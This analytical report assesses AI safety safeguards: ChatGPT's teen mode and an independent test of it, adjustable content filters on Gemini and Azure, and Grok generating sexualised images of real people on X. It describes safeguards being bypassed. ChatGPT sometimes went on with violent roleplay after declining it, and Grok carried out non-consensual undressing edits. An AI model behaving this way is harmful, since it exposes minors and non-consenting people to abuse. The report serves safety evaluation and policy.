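Either the parent or the teenager can unlink the accounts at any time. If the teenager does, OpenAI notifies the parent, who then loses control of the settings and stops receiving safety alerts. The rest of teen mode stays on because it depends on the user's age, not the link. Because of this notice, teenagers can't unlink secretly, and some will stay linked to avoid an argument. But the parent can't restore the link without the teenager's agreement.

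Protection can also end because OpenAI decides the user has become an adult. OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18* describes an automatic process, still rolling out, that removes the teen protections and the parental link after about a week's notice. If the system mistakes a 16-year-old for an adult, the parent receives a warning but can't correct the mistake. Only the teenager can verify their age, and a teenager about to gain an adult account has little reason to do so.

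An adult whom OpenAI wrongly places in teen mode has good reason to complain, and can leave by verifying their age. OpenAI will therefore hear much more about adults in teen mode than about teenagers in adult mode. If it used complaints to adjust the system, it would tend to correct the misplacement of adults, which is the less dangerous error.

### The test of October 2026

The most detailed independent test comes from the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). The institute belongs to Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that reviews media and technology for families. Its testers sent ChatGPT more than 4,000 messages, about half between 13 July and 17 August and the rest after the launch, between 25 August and 28 September. They used accounts with registered ages of 13 to 17, and some with a registered age of 19. The institute rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for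 everyone under 18 and asked OpenAI to keep teenagers off it until independent tests showed that the safety features worked.

In its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026), the institute discloses that industry funders, including makers of some of the products it evaluates, pay for part of its work, but says it keeps full editorial independence. Industry money could make a tester gentler with its funders or harder on their competitors, so we can't tell from the disclosure which way to adjust the results. OpenAI also consulted Common Sense Media on its 2025 parental controls and quoted one of the organization's directors calling them "a good starting point".

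The institute acknowledges that OpenAI may have changed the underlying AI model between July and September, so teen mode may not have caused every difference between the tests before and after the launch. The tests are more useful for showing how ChatGPT behaved after the launch than for measuring the effect of teen mode.

Teen mode is locked on, so teenagers can't lose its protection in the usual way, by switching it off. The testers still found protection missing on accounts with the wrong age, in features that a teenager could leave, and in conversations where the safeguard was on but didn't respond.

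### Teenagers with adult accounts

To test the age prediction, the testers opened several accounts as 19-year-olds and behaved like young adolescents. Over seven days they sent about 1,000 messages in more than 160 chats, about subjects such as middle-school homework, summer camp and wanting a driver's licence. They also told ChatGPT that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged this age, but none of the accounts moved to teen mode.

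OpenAI told Fried (*ChatGPT for Teens isn't safe enough, Common Sense says*, 2026) that age prediction can take up to two weeks and deliberately relies on several signals, not just the age users state. The testers stopped after one week, so the accounts might have moved later, but their result shows that a 13-year-old can use an adult account for at least a week after stating their age.

OpenAI also said that users get some added content protections while they wait, though weaker ones than in teen mode. The testers saw no sign of these protections, but both accounts could be true, because a filter for sensitive content would rarely be triggered by a conversation about summer camp.

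It is reasonable not to rely on one statement, because an adult may be joking, writing a story or asking a question on a child's behalf. Even a small error rate would also affect many people. OpenAI reports 1.2 billion users in *Helping teens learn, plan, and shape the future of AI*. If a system wrongly placed 1% of them in teen mode, about 12 million people would have to prove their age to a verification company or accept a restricted product.

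The institute would accept that drawback and recommends treating every user as underage until they verify that they are an adult. This would close most of the gap, but it would also require hundreds of millions of adults to provide proof of age. OpenAI could instead apply the full teen protections temporarily as soon as a user plainly says they are 13, and remove them if the other signals point to an adult. Some adults would lose features for a few days, which seems minor compared with leaving a child without protection for two weeks.

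ChatGPT may write to a 13-year-old in a suitable tone and mention their age even though the account has none of the teen settings, so a parent may not notice that the conversation isn't protected.

### Features that a teenager can leave

Study hours are the clearest example of a parental control that a teenager can bypass. During the hours a parent chooses, new chats start in study mode, which offers hints and questions instead of finished answers. The teenager can switch an individual chat back to ordinary ChatGPT without changing the parent's settings. When the testers did this, ChatGPT completed all the homework they gave it.

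The institute counted this as a failure, while OpenAI told Fried that it had designed study hours to be flexible after consulting teenagers and education experts. Study hours set a default for how each new chat starts, and the help page describes this accurately. But a parent who sees the study schedule next to quiet hours, which block ChatGPT completely, could easily expect the two to be equally strict.

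Even in study mode, ChatGPT often offered a button to show the answer. The button appeared in 43% of responses on a linked 13-year-old's account and 90% on an unlinked 17-year-old's. With study mode off, ChatGPT showed a reminder about study mode in 91% of the 80 homework tests, but it completed the assignment in every test, up from about 80% before the launch.

The testers were following a script, however, which shows what a determined student can do. A real student might accept the reminder. According to *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Geo News, OpenAI found that users with access to the teen version used study mode more. That is some evidence of what students choose, but neither source gives the opt-out rate, the share of chats in study hours that a teenager switched back.

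Quiet hours worked better because they stopped the app from opening a chat, but the testers still found a way around them through the settings on the teenager's own device. No one has described this workaround as intentional, unlike the exit from study mode.

Break reminders seldom appeared. The testers saw two in nearly 2,000 messages, both in chats with more than 150 messages. They saw none in three-hour sessions with close to 400 messages spread over several chats, which suggests that ChatGPT was tracking the length of each chat and not the time the teenager had spent. OpenAI reported that after nearly half of the reminders, the user took a break or ended the chat within five minutes. Some of those users would have stopped anyway, and we'd need a similar group without reminders to know how many.

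### Missing alerts to parents

The most serious dispute was over the alerts to parents. Testers created more than a dozen new accounts, linked each to a parent's account and left the default settings on. They then posed as four teenagers in crisis, who spoke explicitly about suicide, self-harm or an eating disorder from the first few messages. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour. OpenAI says it aims to send alerts within an hour, but none arrived for any of the accounts.

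An OpenAI spokesperson replied that most of the testing "may have begun and concluded before activation of parental controls was complete". The company told the institute that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can work, and has since added this delay to its help page. The institute said that some of its accounts had been linked for more than three hours and others for less, and that it stood by its interpretation.

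It didn't publish how many accounts were in each group, which greatly affects what the test can show. Suppose alerts were active on five of the accounts. Even if the system caught 45% of such conversations, it would miss all five about one time in 20, so the test couldn't rule out a catch rate that high. With 12 active accounts, the limit would be about 22%. Either rate would be poor for explicit statements about suicide, but the test doesn't establish that the system catches none of them.

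The testers did receive four alerts on other accounts, during the wider tests of how ChatGPT responds to a crisis. Two came before the launch, one three hours after the first serious disclosure and the other three days after. The two alerts after the launch came within an hour of the testers raising the subject. These accounts already contained weeks of sensitive conversations, and the institute concluded that alerts seem to depend more on accumulated history than on how serious a message is.

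OpenAI's explanation also fits the evidence, because an account with weeks of history has been linked for weeks too, so alerts would be fully active on it. A tester could separate the two explanations by linking a new account, waiting a day and only then starting the crisis conversation. If alerts arrived, the delay would explain most of the earlier failures. If they didn't, the institute would have a much stronger case.

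The delay leaves a gap in coverage even if OpenAI is right. A parent who links the accounts because something frightening happened that evening would get no alerts during the hours when they were most worried. Until OpenAI updated the help page, the parent would also have had little way of knowing about the delay.

Sending more alerts has drawbacks too. Trained staff review possible self-harm and eating-disorder cases before OpenAI contacts a parent, which reduces false alarms but takes time. Teenagers may stop confiding in a chatbot that reports them, and an alert might have made things worse for one of the four invented teenagers, whose father was abusive. But OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it would rather risk a false alarm than stay silent. When the institute tested mental health apps made for teenagers, similar disclosures led to a phone call to a parent or guardian within 15 minutes.

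A parent gets an alert only if OpenAI identifies the user as a teenager, the parent has linked their account and the system recognises the danger, so the chance of an alert is the product of three rates. If OpenAI identified the user as a teenager in 80% of crises, 10% of those teenagers had a linked parent and the system caught half of the cases it saw, parents would hear about 4% of all crises. The 10% is roughly Instagram's upper limit, and the other two rates are invented. With these rates, doubling the catch rate would alert parents in only 4 more crises in 100, and doubling the share of linked parents would do just as much.

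### How ChatGPT responded to a crisis

Crisis advice in the conversation doesn't need a linked parent, so it can reach many more teenagers. Before the test, three child and adolescent psychiatrists reviewed 390 messages about mental health and decided that 201 warranted a crisis resource. The testers sent these to 13-year-olds' accounts before and after the launch.

| What the response included | Before launch | After launch |
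|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| A specific medical or mental-health professional | 68% | 58% |
| A general medical resource | 46% | 37% |
| Any of these | 77% | 74% |
| Encouragement to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

The institute's headline finding, that ChatGPT missed more than one in four crisis referrals, is based on the 74% figure. The drop from 77% is only about six of 201 messages, too few to show that teen mode made things worse overall. Mentions of hotlines fell more, by about 20 messages.

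After the launch, 26% of ChatGPT's responses counted as "missed" referrals because they named no hotline, professional or medical resource. Only 6% of all responses failed to mention a trusted adult, so at least three-quarters of the misses must still have told the teenager to talk to one. That advice is useful for many teenagers, but much less so for one who is afraid of the adults at home.

The results varied widely by subject. The share of responses with a hotline fell from 63% to 3% for depression but rose from 4% to 58% for substance use. For suicide and self-harm, it fell from 88% to 77%, while the share that gave some resource was 88% in both periods, below the 95% that the Youth AI Safety Institute requires. The institute sets such a high threshold because a single miss can be fatal, and accepts more unnecessary referrals in return. ChatGPT gave a crisis resource in response to 27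 of 30 messages about ADHD, none of which the experts thought needed one.

OpenAI disputes the trend. It told Fried that its own, larger data showed an increase in hotline resources displayed to users under 18 over the period. Both findings can be right, because real teenagers raise different subjects from the testers. The number of displays could also have risen because more teenagers used ChatGPT or because OpenAI identified more of them. Resolving the disagreement would require knowing the share of crisis conversations in which ChatGPT displayed a hotline.

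ChatGPT was better at refusing harmful requests than at finding help for users. It generally wouldn't provide methods of self-harm or plans for restrictive eating, and the institute's clinicians judged much of its advice sound. It turned down every explicit request for romantic or sexual roleplay, before and after the launch.

Less direct requests were more successful. When a tester spoke to ChatGPT as though it were a partner, it sometimes responded as one. It also said it wouldn't take part in certain violent scenes and then continued them. OpenAI's rules for users under 18 prohibit both, and no setting lets a teenager relax those rules.

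The same was true of the rule against implying feelings. Testers sent 168 messages about friendship, growing up and similar subjects to accounts for a 13-year-old and a 17-year-old. Most responses after the launch were functionally identical to the earlier ones, and ChatGPT still described its tastes and fears. When a tester said their friends thought they talked to ChatGPT too much, it replied both times that the tester didn't have to stop.

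## Content filters that app developers can turn off

OpenAI controls both ChatGPT's model and the app that teenagers use. Many other chatbots, games and office tools come from developers who rent a model from a company such as Google or Microsoft. These developers decide how much filtering their users get.

An AI app usually has several layers of safeguards. The model refuses some requests because its maker trained it to. Separate filters score the user's message, the model's reply or both for signs of harm, and block text that scores above a threshold. The developer also writes rules for the app, usually as instructions that the model receives before the conversation starts.

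According to Google's *Safety and content filters*, the filters block harmful output but don't change how the model behaves. A code sample in the same documentation shows why this second layer of protection can help when a developer's instructions work against the model's training. The instructions in the sample tell the model to be as mean as possible, and the filter, at its strictest setting, blocks the reply as harassment.

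### Gemini's fixed and adjustable filters

Developers who use Google's Gemini models can adjust separate filters for harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit content and dangerous content. Google's *Safety settings* also lists one for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round safeguards. Each filter has four settings.

| Setting | What the filter blocks |
|---|---|
| Off | Nothing |
| Block few | Text with a high probability of being unsafe |
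| Block some | Text with a medium or high probability |
| Block most | Text with a low, medium or high probability |

Probability here means how likely the text is to be unsafe, not how much harm it could do. In Google's example, "The robot punched me" might get a higher probability than "The robot slashed me up", although the second sentence describes worse violence. Google's cloud platform for businesses normally uses both probability and severity, so the same threshold can block different text on the two services.

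Developers can't turn off every protection. Google's *Understand and configure safety settings* says built-in protections against severe harms, such as child exploitation, cyberattacks and dangerous weapons, are always active. Fixed filters also block child sexual abuse material and sensitive personal data, such as bank account numbers. But self-harm falls under the adjustable "dangerous content" filter, so when that filter is off, the app relies mainly on the model's training and the developer's rules to handle self-harm content.

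Developers can also stop the blocking but keep the filter's ratings, which Google recommends for those who run their own moderation. The Off setting returns no ratings, so a developer who uses it has no record of what the filter would have caught. On the cloud platform, anyone can use Off, but Google lets only certain users choose the setting that keeps the ratings.

### Why the adjustable filters now start off

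The adjustable filters used to be on unless developers turned them off. On 24 September 2024, Google announced that it would not apply them by default to two new versions of Gemini 1.5, saying this would let developers choose the configuration that suited their product (Kilpatrick and Basu Mallick, 2024, *Updated production-ready Gemini models, reduced 1.5 Pro pricing, increased rate limits*). The software developer Simon Willison called it "a welcome change". The filters are now off by default for Gemini 2.5 and all later models, so developers who want them have to turn them on.

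Some developers may not realise this. In June 2026, Google's cloud documentation listed the default filter setting as Off in one place and as "block medium and above" in another.

Google now gives a different reason for the default: the model's "inherent safety" makes extra filters unnecessary for most uses. Google also acknowledges that its models can still produce harmful replies, especially when someone explicitly asks for them. Elsewhere, it describes the filters as part of a layered defence against jailbreak attempts. These statements are compatible if the filters rarely catch anything the model lets through.

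To test this, researchers could run a current Gemini model with the adjustable filters off on a large sample of real requests, including jailbreak attempts. People would label the replies for harm, and the filters would score them too. If Google is right, very few replies will be harmful, and the filters will prevent little harm. The sample should include the instructions that developers write for their apps, since these can make the model less likely to refuse. Testing older models on the same requests would show whether newer ones need less filtering. Google's documentation for developers doesn't report such results.

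*Scam2Prompt* (2025) provides some indirect evidence. It tested seven models on 1,377 innocent-looking programming requests that had led earlier models to write code containing malicious web addresses.

| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Requests that produced malicious code | 12.9% | 22.0% |
| Requests stopped by content filters | 40.2% | 1.7% |
| Malicious share of completed outputs | 22.3% | 24.7% |

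Most of Gemini's large safety advantage in the first row came from filtering. Among the requests that each model completed, the difference was not statistically significant. This is evidence against relying on the model alone, at least for this danger, but it may not be evidence for the adjustable filters. If the researchers used the default settings, those filters were off and the refusals came from protections that developers can't change.

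If the blocked requests would have produced malicious code as often as the others did, the filters stopped about 430 harmless programs along with about 120 malicious ones. General-purpose filters caught few of the malicious outputs. OpenAI's moderation service flagged none, and Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged 8.4%. A filter designed to detect hate speech or violence is unlikely to flag a malicious web address in otherwise ordinary code.

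### The same replies with the filter on and off

*Choosing Where and How to Moderate* (Hu, Park and colleagues, 2026) makes a more direct comparison, using OpenAI's models and Microsoft's content filter. Annotators wrote 1,250 prompts about sex, hate, violence and self-harm, ranging from safe to highly harmful. The researchers sent each prompt to GPT-4 or GPT-5.1 with filtering off and had people label the replies. They then worked out what users would have seen with the filter in different places.

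| What the filter checked | Harmful replies shown | Useful replies shown |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.7% | 94.0% |
| Replies only | 2.4% | 85.7% |
| Prompts only | 1.3% | 47.8% |
| Prompts and replies | 1.0% | 45.8% |

Although the set deliberately contained many harmful prompts, more than 96% of the models' replies were harmless without the filter. This supports the idea behind Google's default, but using the filter on both prompts and replies still cut the number of harmful replies from 46 to 12, a reduction of about three-quarters.

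The filter also removed 602 useful replies, about 18 for every harmful one it stopped. Checking only the replies removed between six and seven useful replies for each harmful one stopped, but missed 30 of the 46 harmful replies. Part of this loss is less serious than it sounds, because a refusal counted as useful if it addressed the user's request, and in many cases the filter may only have replaced a thoughtful refusal with a standard notice. Ordinary users also send far fewer harmful prompts, and the filter blocked a much smaller share when the researchers replayed 150,454 real inputs.

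Half of the researchers work at Microsoft, but the results don't reflect well on the company's default filter, which checks both prompts and replies. The prompts were single messages without any developer instructions, so the study can't show how much protection the filter adds in an app whose instructions encourage the model to be rude or explicit.

The figures also apply only if the filter is always on. If developers kept it on for only 10% of dangerous requests, similar to the share of Sky's new customers who took a web filter when asked, it would stop three or four of the 46 harmful replies instead of 34. Developers may be more careful than broadband customers, but we can't say how much protection remains without knowing how many turn Google's filters on.

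A filter matters more when the model rarely refuses harmful prompts. Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, tested a small downloadable model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, with and without a filter called Jev. The model alone answered 73.2% of 720 harmful prompts, and the filter reduced this to 2.4%. However, refusals of safe prompts rose from 1.2% to 10.8%. The researchers counted any reply that wasn't a refusal as an answer. One of them checked 40 of the unfiltered answers to harmful prompts and judged 34 to be harmful. Whoever runs a downloadable model can remove any filter shipped with it.

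### The cost of false blocks

The best argument for adjustable filters is that harmless work can look dangerous. Jev blocked the question "What is suicide?" and a question about choking an opponent in judo. A version that also checked some replies allowed the answer about suicide but blocked a reply about staging a massacre for a TV show.

These errors matter most to people who regularly work with such subjects. A doctor may need a summary of injuries, a lawyer may need to search violent evidence, and a novelist may want a threatening character. Researchers who test moderation systems have to show a model abusive messages to see whether it recognises them. Google gives the example of a video game whose dialogue contains more "dangerous" content than other apps would accept.

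IT administrators can adjust the harmful-content protection in Microsoft 365 Copilot, Microsoft's office assistant, to support police, legal, social-work and medical staff, according to the blogger kurtsh (2026) in *INFO*. The administrator presumably knows what these employees do, while developers of public apps rarely know this about their users.

A better filter can also reduce the need to turn it off. Hu and colleagues tried rewriting flagged replies, then checking the new versions with the same filter. Compared with blocking flagged replies, this raised the share of useful replies from 85.7% to 95.0%, while the number of harmful replies stayed at 30. However, some rewritten replies on subjects close to self-harm left out information about crisis services.

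### When loosening a filter needs approval

Microsoft's Azure service, through which businesses can use OpenAI's models, gives developers less freedom than Google does. By default, it blocks medium- and high-severity violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm in both prompts and replies, according to Microsoft's *Configure content filters*. Any customer can loosen the filters to block only high-severity content. Customers need Microsoft's approval to turn the filters off or have them label content without blocking it.

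Only "managed customers" can apply to delete these controls, and Microsoft says it isn't currently possible to become one. Microsoft's newer documentation, from June 2026, keeps the same restriction. But any customer can turn off the filter for jailbreak attempts, which is on by default. The filter for malicious instructions hidden in documents is off by default.

The approval system can shut out people with a good reason to apply. In *Azure OpenAI API*, a post on Microsoft's support forum, Bell (2026) describes a start-up whose product has to process sensitive data. The start-up had chosen the loosest setting open to everyone, but the filter blocked a prompt that Bell considered harmless, even after the company removed anything that might look suspicious. Microsoft then rejected its request for modified filters and gave the reason as "Unmanaged".

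This comes from one customer, and outsiders can't judge the prompt. But the reason Microsoft gave was the customer's account type, not the product's risk. A developer in this position could move to Gemini and turn off the adjustable filters without asking anyone. Microsoft's restriction would then reduce the number of unfiltered apps on Azure without making that app's users any safer.

Approval also can't prevent mistakes among the settings that anyone may choose. In June 2026, a Microsoft overview described the setting that flags the most content, from low severity upwards, as "least restrictive". A developer who wanted strict filtering and trusted the label could accidentally choose the loosest of these settings.

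### What a deploying company can disable

Other providers put their filters in different places. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) classifies 20 safeguards that operate while a model runs and compares how four providers filter harmful content. Each provider's design suggests what a company building on that service can disable.

| Provider | Filter, according to Ansari | What the deploying company can do |
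|---|---|---|
| Amazon | A paid layer with adjustable settings | Leave it out or loosen it |
| OpenAI | A free moderation service that developers call separately | Never call it |
| Google | Adjustable filters and fixed filters | Turn off the adjustable ones |
| Anthropic | Enforcement on Anthropic's own servers | No off switch described |

The last column is an inference from these designs and covers only the filters in the table. A company that never calls OpenAI's moderation service still gets a model that OpenAI trained to refuse some requests.

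Ansari left out Azure because it largely offers OpenAI's models with Microsoft's business controls added. That reasoning works for many safeguards but not for content filters, because developers can skip OpenAI's moderation service without permission but need approval to turn off Azure's filters.

The company that hosts a model can also add its own protections. Google's cloud platform checks images sent to Anthropic's models for suspected child sexual abuse material, separately from Anthropic's filtering. Which requests get blocked may therefore depend on where a developer rents the model.

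Ansari rates filtering as adequate against users and deploying companies with few resources, but not against more capable ones. A capable company can host a model itself and leave the filters out. But the developer of an ordinary app needs no special skill to weaken the protection, because the provider offers a setting that turns the filters off.

### Users who can't see the setting

The main argument against adjustable filters is that the person at risk often can't tell whether the filters are on. Someone using a companion app sees a name and a chat window, but probably not the model behind it or the threshold for self-harm content. On Azure, the developer can choose a different filter configuration for each request, so the protection may change during a conversation.

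As with ChatGPT's age prediction, complaints give a skewed picture, because users notice when a filter blocks their question but not when a filter is missing. Developers who rely on complaints will tend to loosen the filters.

Google and Microsoft both require developers to follow their usage policies whatever filters they choose. These policies give the provider grounds to act against a harmful app, but users can't tell from the policies how well an app protects them. They therefore can't protect themselves by choosing carefully between apps, which is one reason to keep some protections outside the developer's control.

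Showing users the filter setting would help only a little, because "off" means different things in different apps. Gemini's fixed filters stay on when the setting is "off", while a self-hosted app with its filter off may have no safeguard except the model's training. Users would learn more from tests of how often the finished app gives harmful replies with the developer's own instructions and settings in place.

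## Grok's permissive image settings and harm to other people

Companion app users may not know the filter settings, but they did choose to open the app. Most of the harm from Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, fell on people who had not asked it for anything. From late December 2025, people on the social network X, which xAI owned, used Grok to turn ordinary photographs of women and children into sexualised images, and Grok's account posted the results publicly.

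### The "spicy" setting and the public account

The case involves two tools that accounts of it often merge. xAI introduced the first, Spicy Mode, as a setting on its own website, Grok.com, in August 2025. It lets users generate adult content, including full nudity, according to *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from the European nonprofit AI Forensics. The second is Grok's public account on X. Anyone could reply to a post and ask the account to alter the photo in it, and the new picture appeared in the same thread. AI Forensics found that plain requests were enough. X restricted this account, though the headline of *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* describes the change as a rollback of "spicy" image generation.

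Users chose a permissive setting on Grok.com, but the permissive behaviour was the default for everybody on X, so nobody there had to switch a safeguard off.

All the estimates below count images that Grok's account posted on X. None covers the website or the app, where people made images in private, so we know far less about how much harm came from them. The website and app produced the most explicit material. AI Forensics analysed 2,000 conversations with Grok, apparently from the website and app, and found nudity or sexual activity in the overwhelming majority. But AI Forensics doesn't explain in its brief how it selected the conversations, so we can't tell from them how common such images were.

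Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) explain in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* why Grok's public account spread these images so easily. People previously had to find a suitable tool, upload a photo of the victim, generate the image in private and publish it somewhere else. On X, a user could replace these steps with a single reply, often under the victim's own post.

### How many images

On 31 December, Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini. Grok's account posted 311,762 images in the nine days before that and over 4.4 million in the nine days from 31 December to 8 January, according to *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation by Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026). They got the totals from a company that collects posts on X, then used two AI models to find sexualised images of women and checked a selection by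 hand.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, made a separate estimate, and The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives the figures. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), the first AI Forensics report on the subject, gives an earlier count.

| Source | Images examined | What it counted | Share | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
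| Conger and colleagues | 525,000, from 1–7 January | Sexualised images of women | 41% | 1.8 million in nine days |
| CCDH | 20,000, from 29 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of anyone | 65% | 3.0 million in 11 days |
| CCDH | The same 20,000 | Sexualised images that appeared to show children | 0.5% | 23,000 in 11 days |
| Bouchaud | 20,000, from 25 December to 1 January | People in minimal attire | 53% | None given |

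The three sets of figures are fairly consistent. In Bouchaud's sample, 81% of the people in minimal attire appeared to be women, which implies that about 43% of all the images showed a woman dressed that way. That is close to the 41% from Conger and colleagues, although the dates and definitions differ. Musk sued CCDH in 2023 over its earlier research on X, but the agreement between the figures makes this less of a concern.

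The figure for children is the least certain. It is based on 101 images, so sampling error alone means the true total could be from about 19,000 to 28,000, and mistakes in judging age add further uncertainty. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) treats the estimate as a minimum, referring to "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. CCDH also counted swimwear as sexualised, so some of these images may not meet the legal definition of abuse material.

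CCDH also did not determine how many of the images people made without the subject's consent, as SpaceDaily notes. Some users were altering pictures of themselves. But even if nine in ten of the three million images were harmless, the remaining 300,000 would far exceed the 43,000 videos that one of the largest deepfake forums hosted at its peak.

### Limiting the tool to paying users

X's first restriction, on 8 January, limited image generation through Grok's account to people who paid for certain premium features. Conger and colleagues report that the number of images fell significantly. AI Forensics found that verified users made 22% of the images before the change and virtually all of them afterwards.

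If those users had carried on as before, and nobody had subscribed to get the tool back, 78% of the images would have disappeared. The other 22% of CCDH's three million would still be 660,000 images in 11 days, or 60,000 a day. The payment requirement reduced the number of people who could make the images but didn't stop those who paid. A payment record might make a user easier to trace, which could deter some people, but it can't show whether the person in a photograph consented. AI Forensics accused X of making money from the restriction instead of removing the capability.

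### Blocking edits of real people

About a week later, X announced the first restriction aimed directly at the harm. It said it would no longer let anyone, including paying users, use the account to make pictures of real people in bikinis and other revealing clothing.

AI Forensics found that the share of images showing people in minimal attire had fallen from about half to below 10% by 13–14 January. Much of the fall seems to have come before X announced the block on 14 or 15 January. X may have tightened the filters before telling the public, or paying users may have asked for different kinds of images.

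Conger and colleagues found that after the block, requests for bikinis mostly failed, but users could still get pictures of women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. This suggests that the filter checked for particular garments more than for whether a picture sexualised someone.

Neither restriction covered Grok's website or app, which was a bigger gap. Engadget reported in *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* that the app could still undress real people in images after X acted. On 19 January, AI Forensics was still finding sexual images from Grok's image generator that seemed to show minors, and it passed them to the French authorities.

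Fontana and colleagues then measured how often Grok was still producing sexualised images of real people on X between 19 February and 27 March. From about two million public conversations with Grok, they took the 50,041 with a Grok-generated image they could still retrieve. An AI model flagged 2,643 of these as sexualising a real person at a user's request, and a human annotator confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of the 50,041. Cases occurred throughout the period, and on several days the share was above 4%.

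CCDH counted any sexualised picture, while Fontana and colleagues counted only cases where Grok carried out an explicit request to sexualise a real person, so we can't conclude that the problem shrank from 65% to 3%. AI Forensics used the same definition before and after, which makes the fall it measured better evidence of improvement. The 3.05% also isn't the block's failure rate, because the sample contains only conversations that produced an image. To calculate that rate, we would also need the requests that Grok refused outright.

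The study helps explain why such a block doesn't catch everything. Three-quarters of the confirmed cases combined two or more kinds of change, for example to clothing, pose and setting. Many of these changes look innocent on their own. Fontana and colleagues therefore recommend checking the whole conversation and every image in it, instead of judging each request separately.

In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described an investigation that found these deepfakes still available on Grok. That points to poor moderation, but the deepfakes could be old, so their presence doesn't prove that users could still make new ones.

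### Blocking by country

In January the company also blocked the feature in places where such images are illegal, according to Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days*. Such blocks normally depend on the user's location, so they don't protect a woman in a country that bans these images from a user in a country that allows them. Once the picture is on X, people in both countries may see it.

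It is also unclear what the country block added. If the block on edits of real people worked everywhere, a second block on the same pictures in particular countries would be unnecessary. AI Forensics didn't compare countries, so its results don't show whether the country block made a difference. A country block makes more sense as a way to comply with local law than as protection for the people pictured.

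### Why the user's consent was not enough

Grok users who asked for sexualised pictures usually put someone else's dignity and safety at risk, whereas programmers in bypass mode often risk their own files. In the AI Forensics sample, 95% of the posts that mentioned Grok's account were replies to other people. In 1,469 of the 1,526 cases that Fontana and colleagues confirmed, the user referred to the person in the picture as someone else, and in the other 57 the user presented the picture as their own.

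A user who turns on a permissive setting can confirm that they want adult images and, with a proper age check, that they are an adult, but they can't consent for the person in the photograph. That person never saw the setting and may have learned of the picture only after it was public. "I didn't give you my permission," one woman wrote to Grok in a post that Conger and colleagues quote.

Letting users switch off a safeguard also leaves very little protection against deliberate harm. The 839 users behind the confirmed cases were 4.2% of everyone in the sample who had asked for an image. If X had offered a filter against sexualised edits of real people and only these users had turned it off, the opt-out rate would have been only 4.2%, but coverage would have been zero because all 1,526 cases would have happened with the filter off.

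A service could still offer a setting for explicit pictures of invented adults, since no third party has to consent, but the setting is only safe if the software can reliably tell invented people from real ones. Fontana and colleagues' human annotators sometimes disagreed about whether a picture showed a real person, so an automatic filter will make mistakes too. A stricter filter would block more explicit pictures of real people, but also more harmless fiction.

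### The company's position

On 3 January, Musk wrote that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. xAI's terms likewise make users responsible for what they generate. X said it had "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation, non-consensual nudity and unwanted sexual content, and that its rules apply however someone makes a picture. Neither company answered the New York Times's questions. Some press reports instead quoted Grok's replies, including an "apology", although text from a chatbot isn't a company statement.

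Punishing users has some value, since just nine users accounted for a fifth of the cases that Fontana and colleagues confirmed. But suspending all 839 users immediately after their first case in the sample would have prevented only 687 cases (45%), because the 839 first cases would still have happened. Some users had probably made such pictures before the sample began, so faster enforcement might have prevented more, though suspended users can open new accounts.

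Removing a picture after a complaint also comes too late to stop people seeing it, and X had a poor record of acting on complaints about sexual pictures. Fontana and colleagues cite a 2024 test in which researchers reported non-consensual sexual pictures to X. Copyright complaints led to quick removals, while complaints about sexual content led to none in three weeks.

X's formal risk reports contain little evidence that the company had prepared for this. Vergnolle found that X did not assess Grok in any of its three annual reports under EU law, and that in one it classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". xAI had voluntarily signed the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for AI models, which includes a commitment to identify risks from such material and from non-consensual intimate images.

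### Investigations and blocks

Ofcom, the British regulator, opened an investigation into the social network X on 12 January. It called X's announcement of a block on edits a "welcome development" but continued the case, according to CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?*. On 3 February, Ofcom decided that xAI, the company that made the image generator, was outside its jurisdiction, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation. Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* explains that Britain's Online Safety Act covers a chatbot only if it lets users interact with each other, offers search or produces pornographic material.

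On 14 October, Ofcom narrowed the case to illegal content and how X handles complaints about it. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) says X had fixed a separate weakness that let unverified accounts see some age-restricted pornography. In November the case was still open, and Ofcom had not announced a provisional finding against X. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

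In January, the European Commission ordered X to keep its internal documents about Grok until the end of 2026. Soon afterwards, it opened a formal investigation under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The investigation was undecided in November, and Vergnolle still treated it as open on 3 December. AI Forensics says the act doesn't currently cover Grok's website and app. Vergnolle argues that every version of Grok is either part of X or closely enough related to it that X should have assessed its risks.

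Indonesia and Malaysia acted much faster, blocking access to Grok by 12 January. A national block stops local users from making pictures with any version of Grok it covers, including those that X's restrictions missed. But it also blocks all harmless uses of the chatbot and, like X's own country block, can't stop someone abroad from altering a resident's photograph.

### The EU ban on "nudification" tools

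The EU also changed its AI Act to ban AI systems that create non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. The ban was law in November 2026 but didn't apply until 2 December, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

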